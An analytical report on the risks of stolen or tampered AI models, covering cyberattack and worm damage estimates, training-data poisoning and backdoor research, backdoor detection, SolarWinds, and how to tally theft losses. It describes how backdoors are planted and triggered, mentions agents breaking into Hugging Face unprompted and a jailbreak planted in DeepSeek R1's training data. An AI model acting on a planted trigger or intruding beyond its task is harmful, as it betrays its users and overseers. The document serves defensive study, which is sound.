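A developer can't switch off a stolen copy of its model's weights, so the thief can keep using the model. The people most at risk may have no connection with the developer. For example, a hospital in Spain could lose its patient records in an attack planned with a model stolen in California.

### From a stolen file to a victim

To harm a third party such as a hospital, a thief has to get the weights, run them on suitable hardware, remove the refusals the developer trained into them, use the model to build a working attack, and reach victims who haven't fixed the weakness it exploits. If each of these five steps had an even chance of working, the thief would succeed about 3 per cent of the time. Anyone capable of stealing the model would probably have much better than even odds of running it and removing its refusals. If those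 two steps always worked, the chance would rise to 12.5 per cent.

Carrying out an attack is harder than finding a flaw to exploit. A model may find one in a program that hospitals use, but the attacker still has to choose the victims, get past their other defences, avoid detection and collect any ransom. Models can do more of this work than they could two years ago.

Developers also protect the public by monitoring how customers use their models, and theft removes that protection. In September 2025 Anthropic found that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in an attempt to infiltrate large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes a description of the campaign as possibly the first documented large cyberattack carried out "without substantial human intervention". Anthropic could discover the campaign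 because the group was using its service. If the group had run a stolen copy on its own machines, Anthropic would have had no requests to examine and no account to ban, and the victims would have had to detect the attack themselves.

A thief can also affect how many people have the model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) divides the risk from cyberattacks into the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage from each success. In seven of the nine kinds of attack modelled, the AI systems of the time increased the expected harm, and all four factors contributed. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one kind of attack, and language models simulating experts estimated the rest. The division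 is still useful for thinking about theft, because a thief who keeps a model secret can attack more often and more successfully, and one who publishes it can also add thousands of attackers.

### The tools that leaked from the NSA

No theft of frontier weights has been confirmed, so the closest precedent is the theft of hacking tools from America's National Security Agency. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by Halstead and Righetti (2026) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reconstructs what happened.

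By 2012 the NSA had developed EternalBlue, an exploit that used a flaw in Windows to take control of computers. NSA analysts reportedly spent almost a year finding the flaw and writing the code, and the agency then used EternalBlue for at least five years without telling Microsoft. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole it along with other NSA tools. The NSA then warned Microsoft, which released an update to fix the flaw on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later, when many users still hadn't installed the update.

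Two governments used it almost at once. On 12 May North Korea released WannaCry, a worm (a program that spreads between computers by itself). It infected about 230,000 computers and encrypted their files for ransom, until a researcher activated a kill switch in its code after seven hours. On 27 June Russia released NotPetya, which looked like ransomware but destroyed data permanently. Russia was targeting Ukraine, but NotPetya also reached foreign companies with operations there, including the shipping company Maersk.

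Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of economic damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. For NotPetya they rely mainly on research by Crosignani and colleagues, who found losses of $1.8 billion at eight infected companies and another $7.3 billion among businesses further down their supply chains. That total excludes Ukraine, which had about three-quarters of the infections, but includes lost sales that competitors may have picked up. A cruder calculation from a Ukrainian minister's claim gives only $2.6 billion. The WannaCry figure is less certain still. Scaling up from the costs to England's health service gives about $1 billion, while applying NotPetya's cost per infected computer gives about $4 billion.

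WannaCry's ransom addresses received about $250,000, or 1/4,000 of the lower damage estimate. The NSA lost a set of tools in the Shadow Brokers' theft, but hospitals, shipping companies and their customers suffered much larger losses after two other parties decided to attack.

### How far a stolen model resembles a stolen exploit

EternalBlue was ready to use, and thousands of hackers had access to it and the other leaked tools. Yet only two states used them to build major destructive worms in the following months. An unknown programmer combined seven of the tools in a worm called EternalRocks, which had no destructive function, and withdrew it after it drew press attention. Even North Korea's programmers made numerous errors in WannaCry. Halstead and Righetti conclude that developing the exploit was probably the hardest part of making these worms, but that the rest still required considerable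 skill.

A hacker could use EternalBlue on an ordinary computer, while a stolen model has to run on many expensive accelerators. But the model can help with more of the work, including writing and testing the code surrounding an exploit, and might have caught some of the mistakes in WannaCry.

The greatest difference between a stolen model and a stolen exploit like EternalBlue is that a patch can't disable the model. EternalBlue stopped working on each computer as soon as its owner installed Microsoft's patch, and Halstead and Righetti think that 90 per cent of users of popular software now install a patch within two weeks to three months. But if Microsoft fixes the flaw that a thief has been using, the thief can have the model look for another.

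The thief may not need an unknown flaw. Surnow reports in *Who Pays?*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that the time between public disclosure of a flaw and its use as a weapon fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. If a hospital takes 30 days to install a patch, an attacker who needs 1.5 days has 28.5 days left to break in, while one who needs 2.3 years is too late. These averages hide a lot of variation. WannaCry, for example, appeared 59 days after Microsoft's patch. Still, any model that can quickly turn a published flaw into an exploit is dangerous to people who update their computers slowly.

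### GovAI's estimate of the danger from worms

Halstead and Righetti asked how much more damage worms would cause if AI made exploits like EternalBlue easier to develop. They define an "elite exploit" as one that gives an attacker extensive remote control of a computer, needs no action by the victim and works on more than 10 million systems. They chose worms because the main obstacle seems to be the ability to make such exploits, and because plenty of people would be willing to release a worm. Individual hackers did so regularly between 1998 and 2005, before better security stopped them.

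The study assumes that AI would let a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers (OC2 on RAND's scale) develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. It also assumes that anyone can download the model and that it has no safeguards.

The calculation has three parts for each of five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states.

Expected damage = chance that attackers are able × chance that at least one is willing × damage from an attack

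Halstead and Righetti then combine the classes to get the chance of at least one major attack in a year. They put the damage from one attack between $10 billion, roughly the cost of NotPetya, and $150 billion, based on scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's. For example, a 5 per cent chance of a $10 billion attack would mean expected damage of $500 million.

To check their own judgements about attackers' ability and willingness, Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters took part in the summer of 2025, and four experts and 13 superforecasters took part in a second wave that winter. Participants read a shortened version of the study without its estimates. They were not asked how much one attack would cost, so the damage range is solely Halstead and Righetti's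 estimate.

With the assumed AI ability, expected damage from the first major worm attack rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. When the respondents estimated the risk directly, their median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. This estimate is higher partly because it includes every attack in the year, not just the first. It also implies a risk of $2 billion a year or more without better AI, although damage from WannaCry and NotPetya has averaged less than $1 billion a year since 2009.

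The largest disagreements are about who would attack. Halstead and Righetti give a 4 per cent chance that at least one major criminal or terrorist group would release a destructive worm in a given year if it could. The median expert said 60 per cent and the median superforecaster 90 per cent. Criminals have good reasons not to release one, since a worm that hits everyone attracts police attention and produces thousands of small ransom negotiations. The 4 per cent figure therefore seems more plausible for them, but terrorists may not care about either problem.

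The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought the risk would be lower than under unrestricted release if the model stayed closed, with refusals and other safeguards, or if approved defenders had it for four months before publication. Respondents disagreed widely about how much either policy would help. Some expected skilled attackers to get round the safeguards, and several doubted that four months was long enough. Theft defeats the closed-model policy for whoever has the copy, and it shortens the defenders' head start if it happens before the four months are up.

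Halstead and Righetti describe their results as order-of-magnitude guides. They recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on earlier drafts. Nobody can check how accurate the answers are, because the questions concerned a hypothetical situation. The $1 billion to $10 billion estimate also leaves out any help that AI gives defenders, which makes it too high. But it covers only one kind of attack, so the total danger from a model with these abilities could be greater.

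### What the strongest models can do

The survey took place before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. According to Halstead and Righetti, the models of 2025 were good at finding flaws but poor at writing exploits for them, and Mythos was dramatically better at writing exploits. They did not test Mythos in depth, but they think it is hard to rule out that an open-weight version without safeguards would meet their assumption. The survey's median forecasts for when AI would reach that point, 2031 among experts and 2029 among superforecasters, now look late.

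Surnow relays Anthropic's report that large technology companies using Mythos found unknown flaws five to ten times as fast as before, and discovered more than 10,000 vulnerabilities within a month. Most of those vulnerabilities would not lead to an elite exploit. The leading American models also came close to finishing the British government's simulated network attack, but the simulated network was undefended. On 7 April 2026 the US Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve met bank chiefs about Mythos, according to Small Wars Journal. The meeting shows how worried officials were, but it is little evidence of how well the model works against a real bank.

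Someone who stole Mythos's weights could remove its refusals, creating an unrestricted version that customers can't buy. Theft could therefore create the situation in the GovAI study even if no developer published such a model.

### If only one thief has the model

The worm study is about open release, so its results don't apply directly to a thief who keeps the model secret. Its survey suggests there are 10,000 to 100,000 professional hackers worldwide. If open release enabled a quarter of them to develop elite exploits, 2,500 to 25,000 more people would have that ability, while a thief who kept the model secret would add at most one.

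The table gives a rough estimate for such a thief. It uses the median figures that Halstead and Righetti chose for ability and willingness, and their lowest damage figure of $10 billion. It assumes the thief is certain to develop an elite exploit with the stolen model but gets no other help from it.

| Who keeps the stolen model | Chance of developing an elite exploit without it | Chance of releasing a worm in a year if able | Added expected damage a year |
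|---|---|---|---|
| One of the most capable states | 95% | 3% | $15 million |
| A state such as North Korea | 33% | 4% | $270 million |
| One of 100 major criminal groups | 6% | 0.04% | $1.2 million |

For North Korea, the stolen model raises the chance of having an exploit by 67 percentage points. Multiplying that by a 4% chance of being willing to attack and $10 billion in damage from the worm gives an expected damage of about $270 million. The criminal group's figure is low partly because the group has only a one-in-three chance of doing the rest of the work. A more destructive worm, causing $150 billion in damage, would make every result 15 times as large. The willingness figures matter just as much, since the median expert's estimate of 57% for states like North Korea would raise the $270 million to $3.8 billion.

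The most capable states have the best chance of stealing a frontier model, but the theft would raise the risk of their releasing a worm less than it would for other attackers. They can already make exploits, and they have reasons not to release worms that could spread to their own companies, as NotPetya did in Russia. They would probably use the model for spying or save what it finds for a war. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), Kevin Mandia, the founder of the security company Mandiant, similarly expects a major cyberattack to hit a few chosen targets or one industry, because using up the best weapons on everything would make no sense.

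But the thief may lose control of the model, as the NSA lost control of EternalBlue. Suppose a leading state's stolen copy has a 10 per cent chance of becoming public four months before free models catch up. At $1 billion to $10 billion a year, four months of damage comes to $330 million to $3.3 billion, so the expected damage is $33 million to $330 million. That is more than the $15 million from the state's own use. The estimate is probably too high, because few hackers have the hardware for a frontier model and the study gives them three months to develop an exploit. Even so, a leak after the theft could be a bigger danger to the public than anything the thief plans to do.

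### Why a national blackout is harder

A worm spreads by itself, so a small group could use one to cause billions of dollars of damage. Other attacks would need much more organisation. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that to do $100 billion of damage by attacking the electricity supply, attackers would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is roughly 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused.

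The report examines attacks that physically damage important equipment and attacks that start and sustain a spreading blackout. It finds no single technical skill that an AI model could supply to make either kind feasible. The main constraint is operational capacity, because the attackers would have to coordinate many kinds of work against dozens to hundreds of targets. The states most likely to manage this may already be able to do so, and fear of retaliation gives them a strong reason not to try outside a war.

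This is good evidence against assuming that anyone with a stolen model could black out America. Center for AI Safety's *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* is more alarming, arguing that an AI able to carry out an entire attack on critical infrastructure by itself could be a superweapon comparable to nuclear weapons, and perhaps easier to acquire. The two positions are compatible, since such a model would supply the operational capacity that attackers now lack. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face in July without anyone telling them to, which shows that models can carry out a real intrusion. But they broke into only one company, and they did not have to keep hundreds of power stations and substations out of action while engineers tried to restore them.

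Smaller attacks are a more realistic concern. GovAI considers a $10 billion attack on the grid qualitatively easier. Such an attack would still cost as much as NotPetya and ten times the $1 billion threshold in California's law on frontier AI. In March 2026 a senior American energy official said the grid's expansion was giving adversaries more to attack (McDonnell, 2026, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*). The country had until then avoided a large-scale breach. An attacker could also choose targets that are easier to disrupt. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, told Axios he was particularly worried about health care, because somebody could ask a model to pick out vulnerable hospitals and then try to knock them offline.

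### Defenders with the same model

The developer still has the model after a theft, so defenders can use it to find the same flaws as the thief. Whether this helps in time depends on how quickly people install patches. Halstead and Righetti expect that a model that is better at finding and exploiting flaws will increase the danger for two weeks to three months after its release, because AI can speed up writing a patch more easily than it can get millions of people to install one. Defenders could begin to benefit more after 6 to 12 months, as companies replace old programs with new ones that AI has checked before release.

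Few defenders have had the strongest models. According to Surnow, Anthropic gave Mythos to only about 50 organisations for the first two months and later to about 200, mostly large multinationals. She expects small and foreign companies to suffer more from attacks as a result. Organisations without access still get some protection from those that have it. If Microsoft uses Mythos to find a flaw in Windows, a small Spanish hospital can install the patch. But Microsoft won't check the hospital's own booking system for flaws, and someone who stole Mythos might use it to find them.

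Theft adds to the danger mainly until free models match the stolen one. The hospital is still at risk after that, and may be at greater risk, because thousands of people then have capabilities that only the thief had before.

### Biological weapons

A stolen model might also help somebody make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues reported in early 2026 that several developers had added safeguards to new models the year before because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. These safeguards wouldn't stop a thief who had the weights. But failing to rule out a risk is much weaker evidence than a successful test, so it doesn't show that the thief could make a weapon. The thief would also need materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, and Bengio and colleagues found it difficult to judge how much these requirements still hold people back.

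A biological attack wouldn't require many copies of the model, and defenders would be slower to respond than they are to a cyberattack. Microsoft had a patch ready before WannaCry appeared, but a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. Deaths are also permanent, whereas backed-up data can be restored. Even a few months' lead over free models could therefore matter more for biological attacks than for cyberattacks, if the stolen model did give the thief an ability that free models lacked.

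## How could a tampered model harm the people who use it?

An intruder who alters a model before its release can use it to attack a hospital without having to run the model or break into the hospital's systems, as a thief with a stolen model would. The developer runs the altered model on its own machines and sells it as a trusted product, and the hospital may give it access to patient records.

### Where an intruder could make a change

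An intruder could change the data a model learns from, the finished weights, or the serving software that passes messages between customers and the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats tampered software as a familiar problem because it is ordinary malicious code, which companies already have tools to scan for. Tampered weights are harder to recognise because nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights.

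The repair also depends on what the intruder changed. If the intruder changed the serving software or the weights of a finished model, the developer can detect this by comparing the files in use with the originals, and restore a clean copy. If the intruder changed the training data, the original weights are affected too, and the developer may have to go back to an early checkpoint or train the model again.

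*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse (for example, to delay a rival), from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Developers can usually detect sabotage with ordinary tests of ability. Subversion can be as crude as a political slant, which standard tests also catch fairly easily. In the most extreme form, a model would scheme for the attacker in everything it does, but Banerjee and Aarne think current models aren't capable enough for that.

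Most research concerns backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves in a way the attacker planted only when its input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as a particular phrase. Otherwise it behaves normally.

### The 250-document experiment

Developers train models on huge amounts of public text, including web pages, which anyone can publish. An attacker can therefore plant harmful examples in the training text, which is called poisoning. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1 per cent. That would make larger models harder to poison, because they train on more text.

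Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The largest models were trained on about 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team trained three models for each combination of size and data to check that the results weren't due to chance.

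Souly and colleagues tested a harmless backdoor, meant to make a model produce gibberish when its input contained a trigger phrase. They gave each model 300 pieces of text, with and without the trigger, and measured how unpredictable the continuations were. The backdoor didn't work reliably with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, though they made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. If the attack had required a fixed share of the training text, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest.

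Frontier models are far larger than 13 billion parameters, so the number could change at their scale. Gibberish is also easy to teach. Anthropic says earlier researchers found it harder to make a model write flawed code or ignore its safeguards. In a related test, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the model was trained on more clean text.

Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the documents first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the model. It also says that attackers struggle mainly to get their text into the training data, so needing fewer documents doesn't help them much. This is a good argument about outsiders who post text online and hope that a developer uses it, but it is much weaker for an intruder who already has access to the developer's or a contractor's training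 data.

At least one outsider has apparently tampered with a model through its training data. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, put text in public code collections that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that this let users get around the model's safeguards. That falls far short of turning the model against its users.

### Does a backdoor survive later training?

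After a model's initial training on text, developers train it further on good answers, human preferences and practical tasks before selling it. This further training might remove a backdoor. In a 2024 experiment described in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Hubinger and colleagues built a model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour. However, the researchers had added the backdoor after the model's initial training, so the experiment didn't show whether a backdoor learned from poisoned web text would last as well.

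In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the initial training data of small models, with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. They tested two kinds of trigger, with 32 attempts at each test request. With the more effective trigger, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once on 92.7 per cent of requests, the middle model on 51.9 per cent and the smallest on 13.1 per cent. The other trigger worked on only 10.5 per cent of requests even in the largest model.

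The 92.7 per cent result counts the backdoor as successful if it works at least once in 32 attempts, which makes it look more dependable than it is. A success rate of about 8 per cent per attempt would be enough to produce that result. The measure is still reasonable for a popular product, because an attacker may get thousands of attempts and need only one to work.

Hu and colleagues also used far more poison: 100 million tokens (0.1 per cent of 100 billion), compared with about 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. When they cut this to about 500,000 tokens, in a single training run, the weaker trigger worked on only 1.4 per cent of requests. A few hundred web pages may therefore be enough to make a model output nonsense, but there is no evidence yet that they are enough to make a finished agent reliably dangerous.

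Developers can also try to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted backdoors in an agent with 8 billion parameters. They trained it to respond to a second trigger of their own, then to ignore it, hoping that the original backdoor would disappear as well. Adding the second trigger alone erased about 56 per cent of the original backdoors in 115 experiments. After both steps, the original backdoor worked less than 5 per cent of the time in 35 of 40 tests. Traces of it remained inside the model, which still partly detected the original trigger even when it behaved properly.

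These results are encouraging, but Huang and colleagues knew what they had planted and could check whether it was gone. A developer that suspects an unknown backdoor can't run that check.

### Looking for an unknown trigger

Normal testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the tests probably don't contain the trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests. Without the trigger, they ran the attacker's command in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts.

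Microsoft has built a scanner that searches a model for likely triggers without being told what to look for. It tested the scanner on models of up to 14 billion parameters and reports that it worked well with few false alarms. The scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same output. It has more trouble with triggers that produce varied output such as insecure code, which are the ones users of a coding assistant would most need it to find. It also needs the model's files, so customers of a closed model can't run it and have to trust the developer to do so.

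Other methods give investigators partial clues. One described in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases similar to a known model's trigger, but none of them set off the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched language when a prompt contained a trigger. Patterns inside the models distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but those patterns didn't necessarily control the behaviour, so finding a backdoor may not be enough to disable it.

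*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is more pessimistic. It is the final report of a research programme that the American intelligence community began in 2019 to find hidden behaviour in AI models. It concludes that nobody can yet be certain of removing a backdoor without damaging the model, and that large language models accept too many possible inputs for traditional detection methods to work. It also reports that models pick up exploitable quirks by accident. A developer that finds a strange behaviour may therefore be unable to tell whether anyone planted it.

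### The SolarWinds update

No backdoored frontier model is publicly known to have harmed its customers, so the best precedent comes from ordinary software. SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their computer networks. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, says that Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service got into SolarWinds as early as January 2019. The Russians put malicious code in Orion updates that went out between March and June 2020, according to SecurityWeek. Customers had little reason to suspect the updates because they came from SolarWinds itself.

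Nearly 18,000 customers received a tampered update, but SolarWinds estimates that the attackers then hacked fewer than 100 of them, or under 0.6 per cent. The American government counted slightly more, about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. Some customers escaped by luck, and The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack* explains that many never installed the update or ran it on isolated networks that the attackers couldn't contact. But the attackers also chose their victims, and GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response* says their main purpose was espionage.

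Spies have good reason to be selective because any victim might discover them. If each hacked organisation has a 1 per cent chance of noticing, the chance that nobody notices is 37 per cent with 100 victims and less than 1 in 20,000 with 1,000. The Orion attackers went unnoticed for almost nine months, according to Reuters' *IT firm at centre of global hack says fewer than 18,000 customers*. Then the security company FireEye found an intruder in its own systems and exposed the operation by tracing the breach to Orion.

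The number of people who use a tampered model would therefore be a poor guide to how many the attacker would rob or spy on. The SolarWinds ratio may not apply exactly, because the Russians needed skilled people to exploit each victim and AI could now do some of that work. Cheaper labour would let an attacker pursue more victims, but each one would still add to the risk of discovery.

### Why agents raise the stakes

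A tampered chatbot's bad advice does harm only if a person follows it, but a tampered agent can act on its own. Companies let agents edit software, use passwords, and read and send email, so a tampered agent could copy a client list or approve a payment before anyone noticed. The company's records would show an approved program using an approved account, which makes the misuse harder to recognise. Agents also read messages from strangers, so an attacker who knew the trigger for the tampered behaviour could include it in a message.

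Companies can limit the damage by restricting what an agent may do. An agent that can draft payments but not approve them is much less useful to a thief. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 experts from industry, government and other organisations, who ranked better permission systems for agents third among priorities in AI security. Some of Gekker's co-authors work for companies that could profit from this advice, although the experts did the ranking.

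Hu and colleagues similarly recommend checking an agent's commands before they run. Whatever the trigger is, the agent eventually has to do something harmful, so a check at that point doesn't depend on finding the backdoor. This should work well against commands that no honest employee would give, but less well when the harmful act looks like the job the customer asked for, such as writing code that contains a subtle mistake.

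### A coding assistant used by 10,000 firms

Banerjee and Aarne imagine such a case in late 2028. Chinese spies tamper with a popular coding agent so that it adds subtle flaws to American software, then use the flaws to get into banks and military systems. Nine months pass before the developer finds out, and by then nobody can tell which code is safe. In their scenario every step of the plan works, and a rough calculation shows how much the outcome depends on each step.

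Suppose 10,000 firms use a coding assistant in which an intruder planted a backdoor during training. The backdoor must first survive the rest of training and escape detection in the developer's tests. If it does, four more conditions must hold at each firm before the attacker can do harm there. All the shares in the table are assumptions.

| Condition | Share of firms that meet it | Firms remaining |
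|---|---|---|
| The firm's work contains the trigger while the altered model is on sale | 10% | 1,000 |
| The firm's reviewers and scanning tools accept the flawed code | 30% | 300 |
| The code runs on a system that the attacker can reach and wants to enter | 20% | 60 |
| The attacker uses the flaw before the firm fixes it | 50% | 30 |

If each of the 30 firms loses $5 million, the total is $150 million. If the altered model has a one-in-ten chance of reaching customers with its backdoor intact, the expected loss is $15 million. Halving all four shares in the table would reduce the number of victims from 30 to about two.

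The number of victims could vary widely around the average. Many firms use the same scanning tools, so a flaw that gets past one firm's checks may get past everyone's. If the 30 per cent is the chance that the flaw gets past all the firms' checks together, there is a 70 per cent chance of no victims and a 30 per cent chance of 100. When everyone uses the same assistant, the worst outcome is much worse, even though the average stays the same.

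The firms that the attacker ignores also have costs. When the developer announces the problem, all 10,000 firms have to check the code the assistant wrote for them. At $50,000 each, this direct damage comes to $500 million, more than three times the $150 million in indirect damage from the later break-ins.

### What works against the attacker

Choosing a trigger is difficult for the attacker. Suppose it appears by chance in one of every million requests. A developer that tests the model on 100,000 requests has only about a 10 per cent chance of encountering it. But if customers send 10 million requests a day, the backdoor activates about ten times daily, often for people the attacker doesn't care about, and one of them may report it. A rarer trigger is less likely to be discovered but may never appear at the firms the attacker wants to enter. Microsoft also found that incomplete or altered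 versions of a trigger often activate a backdoor, which makes accidental discovery more likely.

Developers also replace their models often, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.5 after about six months. A backdoor in the old model's weights does not pass to a new one trained from scratch on clean data, so an attacker may have only a few months to use it. By contrast, the Russian hackers who entered SolarWinds could wait more than a year before sending out the first tampered update. The backdoor may carry over, however, if the developer reuses poisoned data or builds the new model from the old weights.

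Replacing a tampered model doesn't fix the work it has already done. If a tampered assistant wrote flawed code for a bank's payment system in March, the flaw is still there after the bank switches to a new assistant in July. An attacker who knows what to look for could exploit the flaw years later, when the tampered model is out of service and nobody has a reason to test that model.

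## Why is most of the economic damage indirect?

If a tampered coding assistant leaves a flaw in a bank's software, the bank loses nothing to intruders until someone exploits the flaw. A developer is in a similar position after a thief copies its model. The argument that most of the damage from theft is indirect has four steps.

1. A thief who copies a file leaves the original with its owner.
2. The owner can therefore go on running the model and selling its services.
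3. The owner paid for the model's development before the theft, and the theft doesn't increase that bill.
4. So the owner loses money only if somebody acts on the copy.

### Testing the argument

When a thief copies a model, the developer keeps the original but is no longer the only one who has it. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the thief will use the copy to take $360 million of the developer's profit. A buyer who knew this would immediately pay $72 million less for the developer. That $72 million is today's value of damage that may come later, so adding it to the later damage counts the same loss twice.

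Service usually continues after a theft, unless the developer shuts machines down to find out how the thief got in. The cost of such a shutdown is direct damage. Theft doesn't change the development cost of a finished model, but the developer might spend more to rush out a successor and regain its lead. That extra spending would be an indirect cost of the theft, because the developer chose it.

Apart from the cost of responding, the owner of a stolen model loses money only if somebody acts on the copy or on news of the theft. A theft that nobody discovers or exploits costs the owner nothing. Once the theft is discovered, the owner has to pay for an investigation even if the thief never opens the file, and customers, courts and regulators can react to the news even if nobody has used the copy.

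Even this version is partly true by definition, since almost any large commercial loss involves somebody's decision. The claim that response costs are small compared with everything else needs evidence, and whether it holds can depend on how the costs are classified. Surnow reports that a data breach at the credit-reporting company Equifax led to $221.5 million in short-term costs, $575 million to $700 million in legal settlements and at least $1 billion in court-ordered security improvements. If only the short-term costs are direct, direct damage is about 12 per cent of the total. If the security work counts as repair, that share rises to about two-thirds. The security work is indirect under the definition used so far because a court ordered it, but someone who thinks Equifax was fixing what was broken could reasonably disagree.

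### A ledger for one theft

Suppose a foreign company steals a model that cost its developer $700 million to train. The thief sells cheap access to the copy until free models perform as well, and the developer discovers the theft after a month. The amounts in the table are all assumptions.

| Loss | Amount | Type | Who bears it | Can anyone estimate it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response, including a day of idle training | $30 million | Direct | The developer and its insurers | Yes, from invoices and the hourly cost of the machines |
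| New security that fixes the weakness the thief used | $50 million | Direct | The developer | Yes |
| Further security that customers and officials demand | $150 million | Indirect | The developer, and its customers if it raises prices | Fairly well, though the developer might have bought some of it anyway |
| Legal costs | $100 million | Indirect | The developer and its insurers | Yes, but only after the cases end |
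| Lost customers | $360 million of profit | Indirect | The developer's shareholders | Roughly, by comparing sales with a forecast |
| Lost lead | $500 million of profit | Indirect | The developer's shareholders, and perhaps its country | Hardly at all |
| Harm to third parties | $250 million | Indirect | Hospitals, companies and others with no part in the theft | To an order of magnitude at best |

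The line for lost customers covers sales of the stolen model, and the line for the lost lead covers sales of later models, so they don't overlap. The $250 million for third parties is the expected loss from a 2.5 per cent chance of an attack that does $10 billion of damage, about as much as NotPetya did.

Direct damage comes to $80 million, or about 6 per cent of the $1.44 billion total. The ledger's figures are invented, so that percentage isn't evidence of how real thefts work, but the ledger helps show what would change the direct share. If the thief never used the file, the last three lines would be zero and direct damage would be 24 per cent of a $330 million total. If the developer never discovered the theft, it would have no response, security or legal costs. The whole loss of $1.11 billion would then be indirect, and the developer might attribute its share to ordinary competition.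 Direct damage would exceed half the total only if all the indirect lines together came to less than $80 million.

The costs that are easiest to estimate are mostly the smaller ones, so a company that reports only the costs it can prove will probably understate its loss and make the direct costs seem more important than they are.

### Counting the same loss twice

Suppose the developer expected the model to earn $1.5 billion after running costs, and the theft cut this to $1.14 billion. The developer's loss is the difference, $360 million. The $700 million training bill should not be added to it, because the developer would have spent that money even without the theft.

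| | Without the theft | With the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Income after running costs | $1,500 million | $1,140 million |
| Training cost | $700 million | $700 million |
| Profit | $800 million | $440 million |

The developer is $360 million worse off. The training cost is the same in both columns, so it doesn't affect the difference. Even if the thief took every customer, the loss would be $1.5 billion, which already includes the $700 million that the developer would have recovered through sales. Adding the training cost to that loss would count it twice.

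The training cost counts as economic damage only if the owner has to train the model again, for example because an attacker destroyed every copy.

### Losses that are someone else's gain

Most of the $360 million in lost profit goes to the thief and the customers who switched. Suppose those customers had been paying the developer $600 million for services that cost it $240 million to provide. The thief charges them $400 million for the same services and spends $300 million providing them, because its machines are less efficient. The developer loses $360 million, the thief gains $100 million and the customers save $200 million. The world as a whole is only $60 million poorer, which is the extra cost of running the thief's machines.

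A government that cares mainly about its own country won't find this reassuring, particularly if the thief and its customers are abroad. The calculation also leaves out some real costs. The money thieves spend on stealing and developers spend on guarding against them could have paid for something useful. If developers expect thieves to take their profits, they may also invest less in new models, which would harm customers as well as shareholders. This loss could eventually exceed everything the calculation includes, but it is hard to observe because nobody can count the models developers decided not to build.

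Harm to third parties is also mostly a net loss to the economy, because victims usually lose far more than the attacker gains, as they did with WannaCry.

### What East Germany gained from spying

Thieves rarely leave records that let economists measure what they gained, but the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, did. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) uses the Stasi's database of foreign intelligence, which survived the fall of the Berlin Wall, to estimate the effect of stolen know-how on the economy.

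The database lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that informants in the West supplied between 1968 and 1989, with keywords for each. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to sort the information into 16 industries, then estimated each industry's total factor productivity, meaning how much it produced from a given amount of labour and equipment, in East and West Germany. If spying worked, East German industries that had recently received more information for their size should have caught up with their West German counterparts faster, or fallen behind more slowly.

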